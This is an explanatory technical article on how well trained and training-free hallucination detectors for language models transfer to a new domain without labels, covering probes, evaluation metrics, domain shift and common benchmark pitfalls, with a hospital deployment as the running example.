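# Using a hallucination detector in a new domain without labels from that domain

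## What a trained hallucination detector is and what changes in a new domain

A hallucination detector scores how likely a language model's answer, or part of one, is to be false or unsupported. Most detectors learn from labelled examples, which are answers that people or another model have marked as hallucinated or correct. An organisation that wants to use a detector often has no such examples of its own.

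A hospital might plan to let its staff ask a language model about its treatment protocols. It can download thousands of trivia questions with reference answers and use them to build a set of labelled answers, but nobody has labelled any answers about the protocols. The labelled trivia answers would be an auxiliary dataset, meaning labelled answers from outside the place of use. The hospital's own questions, documents, model and standard for what counts as an error make up the target domain. The hospital could train a detector on the trivia answers, but before relying on it, the hospital would need a way to find out whether it also detects hallucinations in answers about the protocols.

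### Two meanings of hallucination

"Hallucination" can mean that an answer is false about the world or that it contains something the supplied documents do not support. *SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026), a benchmark that spans six kinds of writing task, includes both in a single definition, but many studies measure only one.

*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) defines the two faults as labelling rules. Both rules apply to an answer split into separate claims, with reference material $R$. Under the faithfulness rule, the answer is a hallucination if $R$ fails to support at least one claim. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is a hallucination if at least one claim contradicts $R$, or if at least one specific, checkable claim is untrue.

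Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference answer is "Canberra". The factual correctness rule and the faithfulness rule both accept "Canberra", and both reject "Sydney" and "Canberra, founded in 1850", which has the wrong date. They give different results for "Canberra, founded in 1913". This answer is factually correct, but the faithfulness rule counts it as a hallucination because the date is not in the reference. The reverse happens when the reference material is wrong. For example, an answer that repeats an outdated dose from a hospital protocol is faithful to the protocol but factually incorrect.

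### Training a detector step by step

Training starts with a set of questions with reference answers. The generator, the language model whose answers need checking, writes an answer to each question.

Each answer then needs a label. People can do the labelling, but researchers usually automate it. One common rule labels an answer correct if its ROUGE-L score, which measures word overlap with the reference, is above a cut-off. Valjakka and colleagues found a cut-off of 0.3 in one detector paper and 0.5 in others, so an answer that scores 0.4 would be labelled correct in the first and hallucinated in the others. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, instead uses a language model, GPT-4o-mini, as the judge. The model compares each answer with a list of acceptable answers and, where one exists, a list of known wrong ones, then labels it correct,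 hallucinated or an abstention. The benchmark leaves abstentions out of the scoring.

Developers next turn each answer into features, the numbers that a classifier takes as input. These may come from inside the generator or from the text alone. Training then adjusts the classifier's weights until its output is high for hallucinated answers and low for correct ones. Developers hold back some labelled answers for testing. Li and colleagues, for example, trained on 60% of each dataset, validated on 20% and tested on the remaining 20%, with the same share of hallucinated answers in each part. This kind of test gives an in-domain score, because the training and test answers come from the same dataset.

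Finally, somebody picks a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm. The hospital can generate answers about its protocols and extract features from them, but it lacks labels, so it has to use the fitted classifier and the threshold from the trivia data.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. As the model processes text, each layer represents every token (a word or piece of a word) as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If those numbers differ systematically between true and false statements, the probe can learn the difference.

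The standard example is SAPLMA (Statement Accuracy Prediction, based on Language Model Activations). Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It’s Lying*, built it for two 32-layer models, OPT-6.7b and Llama 2 7B. They fed a statement to the model and recorded one layer's activations at the final word, which gave 4,096 numbers. They passed these to a network with three hidden layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, followed by a sigmoid, which converts the result into a probability. The network has about 1.1 million weights, against 6.7 billion in OPT-6.7b, so it adds very little computation. Later users vary the input; Li and colleagues, for example, average the activations over all the tokens of the answer by default.

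Azaria and Mitchell do not name the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, write it out as cross-entropy:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[y_i \log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\right]$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for a hallucinated answer and 0 for a correct one, and $p_i$ is the probability of hallucination that the probe assigns. (The original SAPLMA outputs the probability that a statement is true, which is equivalent to swapping the labels.) A hallucinated answer adds about 0.11 to the sum if $p_i = 0.9$ and about 2.30 if $p_i = 0.1$, so training penalizes confident mistakes most.

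Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, including cities and chemical elements. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from another row of a table, such as "hydrogen has atomic number 34." They trained the detector on five topics and tested it on the sixth. With the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for Llama 2 7B, where guessing would give about 50%. The same small network reached only 54% with input from BERT, an older and smaller language model, so the higher accuracy depended on information in the larger models' activations. Azaria and Mitchell tested only whether statements were true, not whether they agreed with a supplied document, which is what the hospital mostly cares about.

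### Detectors that need no access to the generator's internals

A probe needs a model's activations, which companies that sell access through an API generally do not release. Text-based detectors need only the answer and any supporting documents. Some are classifiers, such as LettuceDetect and MiniCheck. LettuceDetect, one of the seven detectors that Huang and Lane compared, labels each token of an answer as supported or unsupported. It was trained on RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators highlighted the passages that conflict with the source or go beyond it. MiniCheck judges one sentence at a time and was trained on synthetic examples. Other text-based detectors, such as FAVA, are language models fine-tuned to write out the unsupported passages. All of these detectors compare the answer with evidence, so Huang and Lane had to add passages retrieved by GPT-5 when a question came without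 any.

Another option is to prompt a general-purpose language model without fine-tuning it. Huang and Lane gave GPT-5-mini the relevant material and instructions to extract the hallucinated spans. This requires no training set, but some labelled examples are useful for testing and systematically improving the prompt, and they set aside 45 for that purpose.

Training-free scores are computed from the generator's own behaviour. One such score, perplexity, measures how improbable an answer is under the generator's own probabilities. For an answer of $n$ tokens, it equals $\exp(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_j \log p_j)$, where $p_j$ is the probability that the generator gave to token $j$. However, probability is only loosely related to truth. Azaria and Mitchell found that OPT-6.7b gave the sentence "The Earth is flat" a probability more than ten thousand times that of "The world is round and rotates". Part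 of that gap comes from the difference in length, which perplexity averages out. But familiar phrasing also makes a sentence more probable, and perplexity does not correct for that.

Another group of training-free scores measures how much a generator's answers differ when it answers the same question several times (five extra times in Li and colleagues' benchmark). Semantic entropy first groups the answers by meaning. In its simplest version, which counts the answers in each group, five answers with the same meaning score 0, a four-to-one split scores 0.50, and five different meanings score 1.61. Answers that all repeat the same mistake also score 0.

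These methods are appealing for the hospital because there is no classifier to carry over from trivia. They still need some labels, because someone has to decide what level of perplexity or disagreement should raise an alarm. Deng and colleagues also observe that trained detectors tend to do better than training-free ones on test data from their own domain. However, trained detectors often lose accuracy on data from another domain.

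### Measuring a detector

The usual summary of a detector's performance is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, with a tie counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

Suppose a detector gives two hallucinated answers the scores 0.9 and 0.4, and two correct answers the scores 0.6 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a hallucinated answer with a correct one. The hallucinated answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.4 and 0.6, so the AUROC is 3/4, or 0.75.

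No threshold entered into that calculation. The measures that describe a working alarm do depend on one. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinated. Recall, also known as the true-positive rate, is the share of hallucinated answers that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of correct answers that it flags. For the same four answers:

| Threshold | Scores flagged | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
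|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.9, 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 | 67% | 100% | 50% |

The base rate is the share of all answers that are hallucinated, here 50%. It depends on the domain and the generator, not the detector.

Because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, a detector can keep a respectable AUROC in new material while its threshold stops working. Azaria and Mitchell saw this when they trained probes on their six topics and tested them on 245 sentences written by OPT-6.7b. With activations from the 28th layer, the AUROC was 0.76, but accuracy at the usual threshold of 0.5 was only 64%. SAPLMA classified about 70% of the sentences as true, while human judges had marked 49% as true. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a new threshold, which averaged 0.88, and accuracy on the remaining sentences rose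 to 71%. Choosing that threshold required labels from the new material, which the hospital doesn't have.

### Three ways a domain can differ

We write $x$ for the detector's input and $y$ for the label, where $y = 1$ means hallucinated. The trivia set and the hospital each have their own joint distribution, which factors in two ways: $p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x) = p(y)\,p(x \mid y)$. Statisticians name each kind of change between domains after the factor that changes.

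Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, $p(x)$, while the rule that connects inputs to labels, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Trivia answers are a few words about films and rivers, while the hospital's answers are paragraphs about doses and contraindications. What makes a statement false is the same in both places, but the classifier learned its boundary from the trivia answers, and nothing in training determined where the boundary should be for paragraphs about drugs. Even a small change in the inputs can make a detector fail. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Levinstein and Herrmann in which SAPLMA's accuracy fell to chance once the test sentences contained negations.

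Label shift is a change in the base rate of hallucination, $p(y)$, with no change in what hallucinated answers or correct answers look like. If this holds exactly, recall, the false-positive rate and AUROC stay the same, and only measures that depend on the base rate, such as precision, change. Base rates vary a good deal. With the same three generators and the same human labelling rule, Valjakka and colleagues counted 30% of answers as hallucinated on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and 72% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Each figure is based on about 300 answers. Changing the generator can also change the base rate. In the RAGTruth figures that Dubanowska and colleagues report, 46% of Llama 2 7B's summaries contained hallucinations, against 22% of Llama 3 8B's. Neither comparison is pure label shift, because harder questions and newer models also produce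 different-looking answers.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y \mid x)$. The label means something different in the new domain, so the same answer can need the opposite label. Suppose the model answers a question about a drug with a correct dose that appears in a standard textbook but not in a hospital's protocols. A detector trained on a trivia dataset labeled for truth would learn to pass such an answer. But the hospital wants every statement to be traceable to its protocols, so it would want the answer flagged.

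Concept shift can be hard to tell from a difference in base rate. Huang and Lane found that hallucinated text made up 3% of the summaries in RAGTruth and 47% of those in an older collection. They suspect that both the annotation guidelines and the models that wrote the summaries contributed to such gaps. If so, some of the difference reflects what the annotators counted as a hallucination.

The hospital can collect as many unlabelled answers as it likes, but they only give information about $p(x)$. This makes covariate shift easy to detect, because if a simple classifier can distinguish hospital answers from trivia answers, the inputs differ. The hospital cannot determine from unlabelled answers whether that difference harms the detector.

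Detecting label shift from unlabelled data requires an assumption, such as that the detector's recall and false-positive rate have stayed the same. Suppose the detector has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% on trivia, where 30% of answers are hallucinated. It will flag 31% of trivia answers. On the hospital's answers, it flags 45%. If recall and the false-positive rate are unchanged, the base rate must have risen to 50%. But the detector would also flag 45% if the base rate and recall were unchanged and the false-positive rate had tripled to 30% on the unfamiliar text.

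Concept shift can be impossible to detect from unlabelled answers, because the answers may be the same in both domains and differ only in how they should be labelled. The hospital can look for it by comparing the trivia dataset's labelling instructions with its own definition of a bad answer and looking for cases, like the textbook dose, where the two disagree.

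## Reading a benchmark score before relying on it

A published score is useful to the hospital only if the test that produced it resembles the hospital's own situation. The most important thing to compare is the data the developers had when they trained and tuned the detector.

### Four situations and the tests that match them

Deployers with labelled answers from the target domain can train a detector on some of them, set its threshold with others and test it on the rest.

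The hospital has labelled trivia answers and unlabelled answers of its own. It may be able to adapt the detector to its own answers, but without labels it cannot count the detector's mistakes on them.

Other deployers have only an auxiliary dataset. A company that sells a detector, for example, has no data from its future customers' domains. The hospital was in the same position before it set up its model.

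A deployer may also have neither answers of its own nor suitable labelled answers from elsewhere. This could happen to a hospital whose staff work in a language that no labelled dataset covers. Such a deployer has to use a training-free score, or a detector that somebody else trained, with whatever threshold comes with it.

| What the deployer has | Test design that matches |
|---|---|
| Labelled target data | Split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other |
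| Unlabelled target data and an auxiliary dataset | Train on one labelled dataset plus the unlabelled answers of another, then test on the other |
| Only an auxiliary dataset | Train on one dataset and test on another, or hold out one dataset of many |
| Nothing | Run a ready-made detector or training-free score, with its settings fixed, on a dataset its developers never used |

Benchmarks usually split their data into training and test sets at random, as Li and colleagues did separately for each dataset in theirs. The training and test answers then share a generator, a labelling rule and a base rate, so there is no covariate, label or concept shift between them. The resulting in-domain score fairly predicts how the detector will perform for a deployer who has labelled data from the target domain, as long as related answers stay on the same side of the split. If six models answer the same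 question and their answers fall on both sides, the detector will be tested on questions it was trained on.

Training on one dataset and testing on another comes closer to the hospital's problem, but it measures only one transfer loss, and another pair of datasets might give a very different one. Holding out each dataset in turn gives more information. With six datasets, researchers train on five and test on the sixth, repeating until each has been the test set once. The spread of the six results gives some idea of how the detector might perform in a seventh domain, and a cautious deployer will look at the worst result as well as the average.

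Even a test on held-out topics can be too easy. Azaria and Mitchell held out one topic at a time, but they built most of the false sentences on every topic in the same way, by swapping values in a table. They therefore tested the detector on new subjects but hardly at all on new kinds of text.

### RAGTruth and its three tasks

A test can also look broader than it is. The clearest example involves RAGTruth, the human-annotated dataset used to train LettuceDetect. It covers retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the request. The hospital's system would work this way.

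Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected 2,965 inputs for *RAGTruth* and gave each one to six generators: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B and three sizes of Llama 2. This produced 17,790 answers across three tasks.

| Task | Material given to the model | Inputs | Answers with a hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | An everyday question and three web passages | 989 | 29% |
| Data-to-text writing | A structured record of a restaurant or nightlife business, with up to three customer reviews | 1,033 | 69% |
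| Summarization | A news article | 943 | 30% |

Two annotators independently labelled each answer using a faithfulness rule, and a third review followed if their labels differed considerably. The annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer contained a hallucination.

The high hallucination rate in data-to-text writing comes partly from the format. The records are in JSON, which lists fields and their values, and the models often mishandled times and attributes. The rate also comes partly from a labelling decision. When a field was empty, some models wrote that the business lacked that feature, and the annotators marked this as a hallucination. Niu and colleagues tagged these cases, along with unsupported claims that might be true, so that users can apply a different standard to them.

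The test set consists of 150 inputs drawn at random from each task, and the rest are used for training. *LUMINA* (2025), a paper about a more recent detector, reports 15,090 training answers and 2,700 test answers. Because the split is random, it matches the situation of a deployer who has labelled data from the target domain.

Niu and colleagues reported a separate F1 score for each task. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. A version of Llama 2 13B that they fine-tuned on the training set scored 88% on data-to-text writing, 68% on question answering and 59% on summarization. Its F1 over all three tasks was 79%, which would mislead someone who only wanted to check summaries.

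F1 also depends on the base rate. A rule that flags every answer has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate $p$, so its F1 is $2p/(1+p)$. That is 81% at a base rate of 69%, and 46% at a base rate of 30%. GPT-4-turbo, which Niu and colleagues prompted to find hallucinations without fine-tuning it, had an F1 of 78% on data-to-text writing and 48% on summarization. Both scores are about what flagging every answer would achieve.

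### A high score from the type of task alone

Many later papers reported only a pooled score, which treats the answers from all three tasks as one set. Dubanowska and colleagues showed how little such a score can mean by using a "naïve classifier", which ignores what an answer claims and gives a score of 1 to every data-to-text answer and 0 to every other answer.

Its result is easy to reproduce for the 450 test answers that Llama 2 7B wrote. The paper's tables include classifiers that flagged every answer in a task, and the precision of such a classifier equals the base rate. The three precisions are 82%, 34.67% and 34%, which correspond to 123, 52 and 51 hallucinated answers out of 150. (The generator's rates over the whole dataset are higher, at 86%, 52% and 46%.)

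| Task | Hallucinated | Correct | Naïve classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-to-text writing | 123 | 27 | Flags all |
| Question answering | 52 | 98 | Flags none |
| Summarization | 51 | 99 | Flags none |
| Total | 226 | 224 | |

The classifier catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers, a recall of 0.54. It wrongly flags 27 of the 224 correct answers, a false-positive rate of 0.12. Because it gives only two different scores, its AUROC follows from these two numbers. A randomly chosen hallucinated answer scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one with probability $R(1-F)$, where $R$ is recall and $F$ is the false-positive rate. The two tie with probability $RF + (1-R)(1-F)$, and a tie counts as half, so

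$$\text{AUROC} = R(1-F) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[RF + (1-R)(1-F)\right] = \frac{1 + R - F}{2} = \frac{1 + 0.544 - 0.121}{2} \approx 0.71$$

Dubanowska and colleagues report 0.7119, which matches the value calculated from the inferred counts. The classifier gives every answer within a task the same score, so its AUROC on any one task is exactly 0.5.

They compared it with *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024), which at the time had the best published results on RAGTruth. ReDeEP is based on the idea that a model hallucinates when it relies too little on the supplied documents and too much on what it learned in training. For each token of the answer, the detector computes one number for the model's reliance on the documents and another for its reliance on what it learned in training.

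The external context score $E$ comes from attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each selected head, the detector finds the 10% of document tokens that the head attends to most and averages their hidden states. $E$ is the similarity between that average and the hidden state of the answer token. The parametric knowledge score $P$ comes from the feed-forward layers, which are thought to store much of what a model has learned. It measures how much a layer changes the model's prediction of the next token. The hallucination score for token $t$ is

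$$H(t) = \alpha \sum_{l \in \mathcal{F}} P_l(t) - \beta \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} E_h(t)$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is a set of selected layers, $\mathcal{A}$ is a set of selected heads, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. The score for the whole answer is the average over its tokens. A second version works on chunks of text instead of tokens.

Dubanowska and colleagues ran the token version on each task separately. Its AUROCs were as follows:

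| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP, all tasks pooled | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Naïve classifier, all tasks pooled | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.71 or 0.73 |
| ReDeEP, data-to-text writing | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| ReDeEP, question answering | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| ReDeEP, summarization | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

(The paper gives two values for the naïve classifier on Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 was not among the original six generators, and Sun and colleagues had its answers annotated themselves.)

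For every generator, the pooled score is higher than the score on any single task. This happens because AUROC compares every hallucinated answer with every correct one, and pooling adds pairs of answers from different tasks. For Llama 2 7B, 226 hallucinated and 224 correct answers make 50,624 pairs, and only 13,466 of these (27%) have both answers from the same task. In the other 73%, a detector can often rank the two answers correctly just by recognizing the task.

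If the pooled and separate figures come from the same scores, ReDeEP ordered about 55% of the same-task pairs correctly and about 80% of the mixed pairs. The naïve classifier's figures are 50% and 79%. A hospital that just wants to check answers about its protocols needs to know which of two protocol answers is more likely to be wrong, so the same-task figure is the relevant one, and there ReDeEP was only slightly better than guessing. The 0.40 on data-to-text writing rests on only 27 correct answers and has a standard error of about 0.06, so the detector may have no signal there rather than being worse than guessing.

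This doesn't prove that ReDeEP works by recognizing the task. It might detect a real tendency of the model to rely too little on its source when it writes from JSON. But the model's activations do contain information about the task. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama 2 7B to tell the JSON task from the others, and it made no errors on the test set. Either way, a signal that only separates kinds of task is little help to someone who uses the model for a single kind.

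Trained probes show the same pattern. In Dubanowska and colleagues' runs on Llama 2 7B, SAPLMA had a pooled AUROC of 0.75 but only 0.55 to 0.60 within tasks. A simpler linear probe did better, with 0.80 pooled and 0.64 to 0.69 within tasks, so there was some signal to find when the training and test answers came from the same dataset. (When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, the results were close to chance.)

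Pooling answers from different generators carries the same risk. RAGTruth (Niu et al.) reports hallucinations in 14% of GPT-4's answers and 66% of Mistral 7B's. A detector tested on a mix of these answers can score well by recognizing which model wrote each one.

### Settings that depend on labels from the test domain

A deployer without labels may not be able to reproduce ReDeEP's published scores. ReDeEP does not train a classifier on hidden states, and later papers describe it as unsupervised, but Sun and colleagues used labelled answers from each test dataset to choose how many heads and layers to include and what weight to give $\beta$. For RAGTruth, they used a validation set of labelled answers set aside for this purpose. For Dolly, a smaller dataset of summaries, answers and extracted facts, they used two-fold validation, in which each half of the data is normally used to choose the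 settings for the other.

The chosen settings differ widely between datasets. With Llama 3 8B, the token version uses three heads, 30 layers and a $\beta$ of 0.4 on RAGTruth, but one head, one layer and a $\beta$ of 0.1 on Dolly.

Dubanowska and colleagues swapped the settings between Dolly and RAGTruth to see how much this mattered. On Dolly, ReDeEP had an AUROC of 0.62 with settings chosen on Dolly and 0.50, no better than chance, with settings chosen on RAGTruth. On RAGTruth, the AUROC fell only from 0.75 to 0.72 when the settings came from Dolly. That may be because the type of task predicts the label so well on RAGTruth, whatever the settings.

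So the 0.62 applies to a deployer with labelled target data. Someone who has only an auxiliary dataset should expect a score nearer 0.50, at least for this pair of datasets. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend tuning a detector on one dataset and evaluating it on another, including for unsupervised methods.

Labels from the test domain can also be used to choose a probe's layer, a prompt's wording or the threshold. For detectors that output a continuous score, *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) uses the threshold that gave the highest F1 on the test set, explaining that the validation and test sets had different hallucination rates. The paper acknowledges that this may make the F1 values optimistic. A deployer in a new domain faces the same difference in rates but has no test labels to correct for it.

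### Seven requirements for a realistic benchmark

Chen and colleagues, who work at Amazon and Carnegie Mellon University, set out what a benchmark should contain if its scores are to mean something in practice:

- Organic hallucinations, which a model produced in the course of an ordinary task and not because someone asked it to make a mistake.
- Test labels that people have verified.
- Long source material of the kind that RAG systems retrieve.
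- Training labels with realistic errors, since most teams cannot afford clean ones.
- Both kinds of unfaithful content: claims that contradict the source and claims that the source does not mention.
- Answers from several generators.
- Material from several domains.

They checked 23 existing benchmarks against this list, and none met every requirement. RAGTruth lacked only the noisy training labels. They built their own benchmark, TRIVIA+, to meet all seven requirements.

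There is a strong case for testing a detector on organic hallucinations, which models produce without being told to. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned a Mistral 7B model separately on three datasets and tested it on held-out answers from each. Its AUROC was 0.999 on HaluEval, whose wrong answers came from a model told to produce them, 0.871 on the question-answering part of RAGTruth, and 0.777 on TRIVIA+. The datasets differ in other ways, but the near-perfect score on HaluEval suggests that mistakes made on request contain traces that real mistakes lack. If a hospital made its own test set by asking a model to write wrong answers about its protocols, it should expect the score to overstate how well the detector catches real mistakes.

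TRIVIA+ contains 3,224 answers by three generators to questions from five older datasets, which cover Wikipedia, web searches, medical documents about COVID-19 and reasoning over paragraphs. The source material is up to 94,000 characters long. To find enough hallucinations, Chen and colleagues kept questions on which one generator's answer had very little word overlap with the reference answer, which brought the share of hallucinated answers to about 35%. The hallucinations occurred naturally, but because of this selection, the 35% rate is not an estimate of how often a deployed model hallucinates.

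Some doubt about the labels remained after people checked them. After two rounds of training, individual annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. Chen and colleagues therefore collected up to six votes per item. For items with three independent votes, Fleiss' kappa was 0.46, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

TRIVIA+ also has the weakness that Dubanowska and colleagues found in pooled RAGTruth scores. The share of hallucinated answers ranges from 14% for the COVID-19 questions to 50% for DROP, the paragraph-reasoning dataset, and the main results pool all five sources. Based on the published counts, a rule that scored each answer by its source's hallucination rate, without reading the answer, would have an AUROC of about 0.66 over the whole dataset. The detectors in Chen and colleagues' main experiments had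 AUROCs between 0.73 and 0.80, which is a much smaller improvement over this rule than over random guessing, which has an AUROC of 0.5.

ReDeEP scored below it, at 0.59 or 0.60 depending on the size of the model that computed its scores. This was partly because of memory limits. The method has to store the attention between every pair of tokens, and for 14% to 22% of the test answers this needed more memory than a 95 GB graphics card has. Chen and colleagues gave those answers an uninformative score of 0.5. A hospital with long protocols could run into the same limit.

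Every detector had a lower F1 on source material of more than 5,000 characters than on material of less than 1,000, by 0.09 to 0.23. Chen and colleagues conclude that all detectors get much worse on long material, but the base rate of hallucinations was also lower there, at 28% against 40%, and that alone reduces F1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they prompted to act as a judge, had a recall of 82% and a false-positive rate of about 29% on TRIVIA+ as a whole. If both rates had been the same at every length, its F1 would still have dropped from about 0.73 to 0.64, which matches the drop they measured. The fine-tuned Mistral model's F1 fell by 0.22, which is more than the lower base rate alone could cause.

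A benchmark can cover several domains without testing transfer between them. Chen and colleagues trained and tested the fine-tuned detector on the same dataset each time, and they list training on one benchmark and testing on another as future work.

### Errors in the test labels and in the training labels

Chen and colleagues also measured what happens when labels are wrong, which matters to anyone who plans to let a language model do the labelling. They made four faulty sets of labels for TRIVIA+:

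- Labels from a language model, which were right for 74.9% of answers.
- The final labels, altered wherever a few randomly chosen annotators had disagreed with them.
- The final labels, with some replaced at random by the label of an annotator who had disagreed.
- The final labels, with some flipped at random.

In the last three sets, 15% of the labels were wrong. The first experiment used the faulty labels only for testing. The detectors stayed the same, so any change in F1 is measurement error.

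| Labels used for testing | Prompted judge with three examples | SelfCheckGPT | Fine-tuned Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified by people | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| From a language model | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| A few dissenting annotators | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Scattered dissenting labels | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Random flips | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

(SelfCheckGPT compares an answer with other answers to the same question. This version used Claude 3.5 Sonnet.)

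The prompted judge seemed close to excellent when a language model supplied the labels, but its real F1 was 0.69. This is probably because two language models tend to misread the same answers, so the test counts their shared mistakes as successes. Random labelling errors instead made every detector look worse than it was. The risk of shared mistakes is a good reason to distrust a high score for a prompted language model if another language model labelled the test data. That risk is probably smaller when the labelling model is given a list of acceptable answers, as in Li and colleagues' benchmark, because it has less to judge.

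The second experiment used the faulty labels for training and the verified ones for testing. The fine-tuned detector's F1 fell from 0.66 to between 0.63 and 0.64, while the prompted judge, which was given only three labelled examples, hardly changed. Random flips did as much damage as the other kinds of error, and Chen and colleagues report no significant difference. These results don't support the claim in their introduction that errors concentrated on difficult answers do significant harm, unlike random ones. With 645 test answers, all of these changes are small enough to be partly due to chance.

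Mistakes in the trivia labels are therefore a smaller worry for the hospital than mistakes in whatever labels it uses to judge the detector. But the evidence comes from one dataset and one fine-tuned model, with training and test answers from the same domain.

### Questions to ask about a published score

- What did the developers have from the test domain? Labels that they used to choose settings, layers, prompts or thresholds count as well as training labels.
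- Does the score pool tasks, sources or generators with different hallucination rates? If so, look for the score within each one.
- How well would a rule do that flags everything, or that only looks at the type of task?
- Who or what labelled the test answers, and does the labelling rule match your own definition of a bad answer?
- Did the hallucinations arise in ordinary use, or did someone ask a model to produce them?
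- How many hallucinated and how many correct answers does the score rest on, in the part of the test most like your domain?
- Did the detector manage to process every answer, and are your own documents any longer?

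## How much hidden-state probes lose on a new dataset or model

In 2023, Sky CH-Wang and colleagues trained probes on three tasks in which a model writes from supplied material, such as summarization, and found that a probe trained on one task did poorly on the others. Some later studies report a loss of only a few percentage points, while others report scores no better than guessing. Much of this difference arises because the studies changed different things between training and testing, from the wording of the prompt to the language model itself.

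### A new prompt

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, made the smallest change. They studied mistakes that a model makes even though it can give the right answer. They took questions from TriviaQA and from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and collected six answers to each from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When all six were correct, they asked the question again with a different prompt. One kind told the model to be truthful, another imitated a hesitant person, a third described a weak student who only needed to pass a test, and a fourth resembled ordinary requests. The models now got 4% to 14% of these questions wrong.

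Simhi and colleagues then trained a linear probe on the 15th layer to separate the new mistakes from correct answers. For Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA, a probe trained with one kind of prompt and tested with another scored within 5% of a probe trained and tested with the same kind. The scores were this close even though the prompts often caused mistakes on different questions. Of the questions that a model missed under at least one of two kinds of prompt, it missed only 29% to 47% under both.

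This is a narrow kind of transfer, because the questions all came from the same dataset. If a question appeared in the training data under one prompt and in the test data under another, the probe had an advantage it would lack on new questions. The experiment also left out every question that the model failed in all six attempts, which was about 30% of TriviaQA and more than 60% of Natural Questions, and the hospital would want to catch those mistakes too.

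### New questions with short answers

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ICR Probe*, changed the dataset but used only short questions with short answers. They drew 10,000 examples each from HaluEval, HotpotQA, TriviaQA and SQuAD, whose questions are about Wikipedia paragraphs.

Most probes read the hidden states themselves. The ICR Probe reads a summary of how each layer changes them, which Zhang and colleagues expected to depend less on the subject of the text. For each token $i$ and layer $\ell$, the calculation has three steps:

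1. Average the layer's attention over all its heads. This gives a distribution, $\mathrm{Attn}_i^\ell$, over the tokens that the model can draw on.
2. Take the change that the layer made to the token's hidden state and measure how far it points towards the hidden state of each of those tokens. Rescaling these lengths to add up to 1 gives a second distribution, $\mathrm{Proj}_i^\ell$.
3. Compare the two distributions on the 20 tokens that received most attention:

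$$\mathrm{ICR}_i^\ell = \mathrm{JSD}\left(\mathrm{Proj}_i^\ell,\ \mathrm{Attn}_i^\ell\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. A low score suggests that the layer mostly moved information from the context into the token, while a high score suggests more influence from the feed-forward part of the layer, and so from learned knowledge. Averaging the scores over the tokens gives one number per layer, so the input for Gemma 2 9B has 42 numbers, whereas SAPLMA would use thousands.

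On Gemma 2 9B, the average loss on a new dataset was 8.6% for the ICR Probe and 10.2% for SAPLMA. It was 11.7% for a semantic entropy probe, which uses the hidden states of one answer to predict how much repeated answers would differ in meaning. (The paper does not make clear whether these are percentage points of AUROC or shares of the original score.)

For two other models, Zhang and colleagues give the ICR Probe's AUROC for every pair of datasets. Such a grid is called a transfer matrix. Each row is a training set and each column a test set, so the in-domain scores lie on the diagonal. These are the results for Llama 3 8B:

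| Trained on | Tested on HaluEval | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on HotpotQA | Tested on TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | **0.76** | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| SQuAD | 0.73 | **0.76** | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| HotpotQA | 0.78 | 0.73 | **0.80** | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.67 | **0.73** |

For a deployer, the useful comparison is down a column of the matrix, where the test dataset stays the same. The hospital would compare a probe trained elsewhere with one trained on its own protocols, testing both on those protocols. Comparing along a row mixes the probe's drop in performance with the difficulty of the new dataset.

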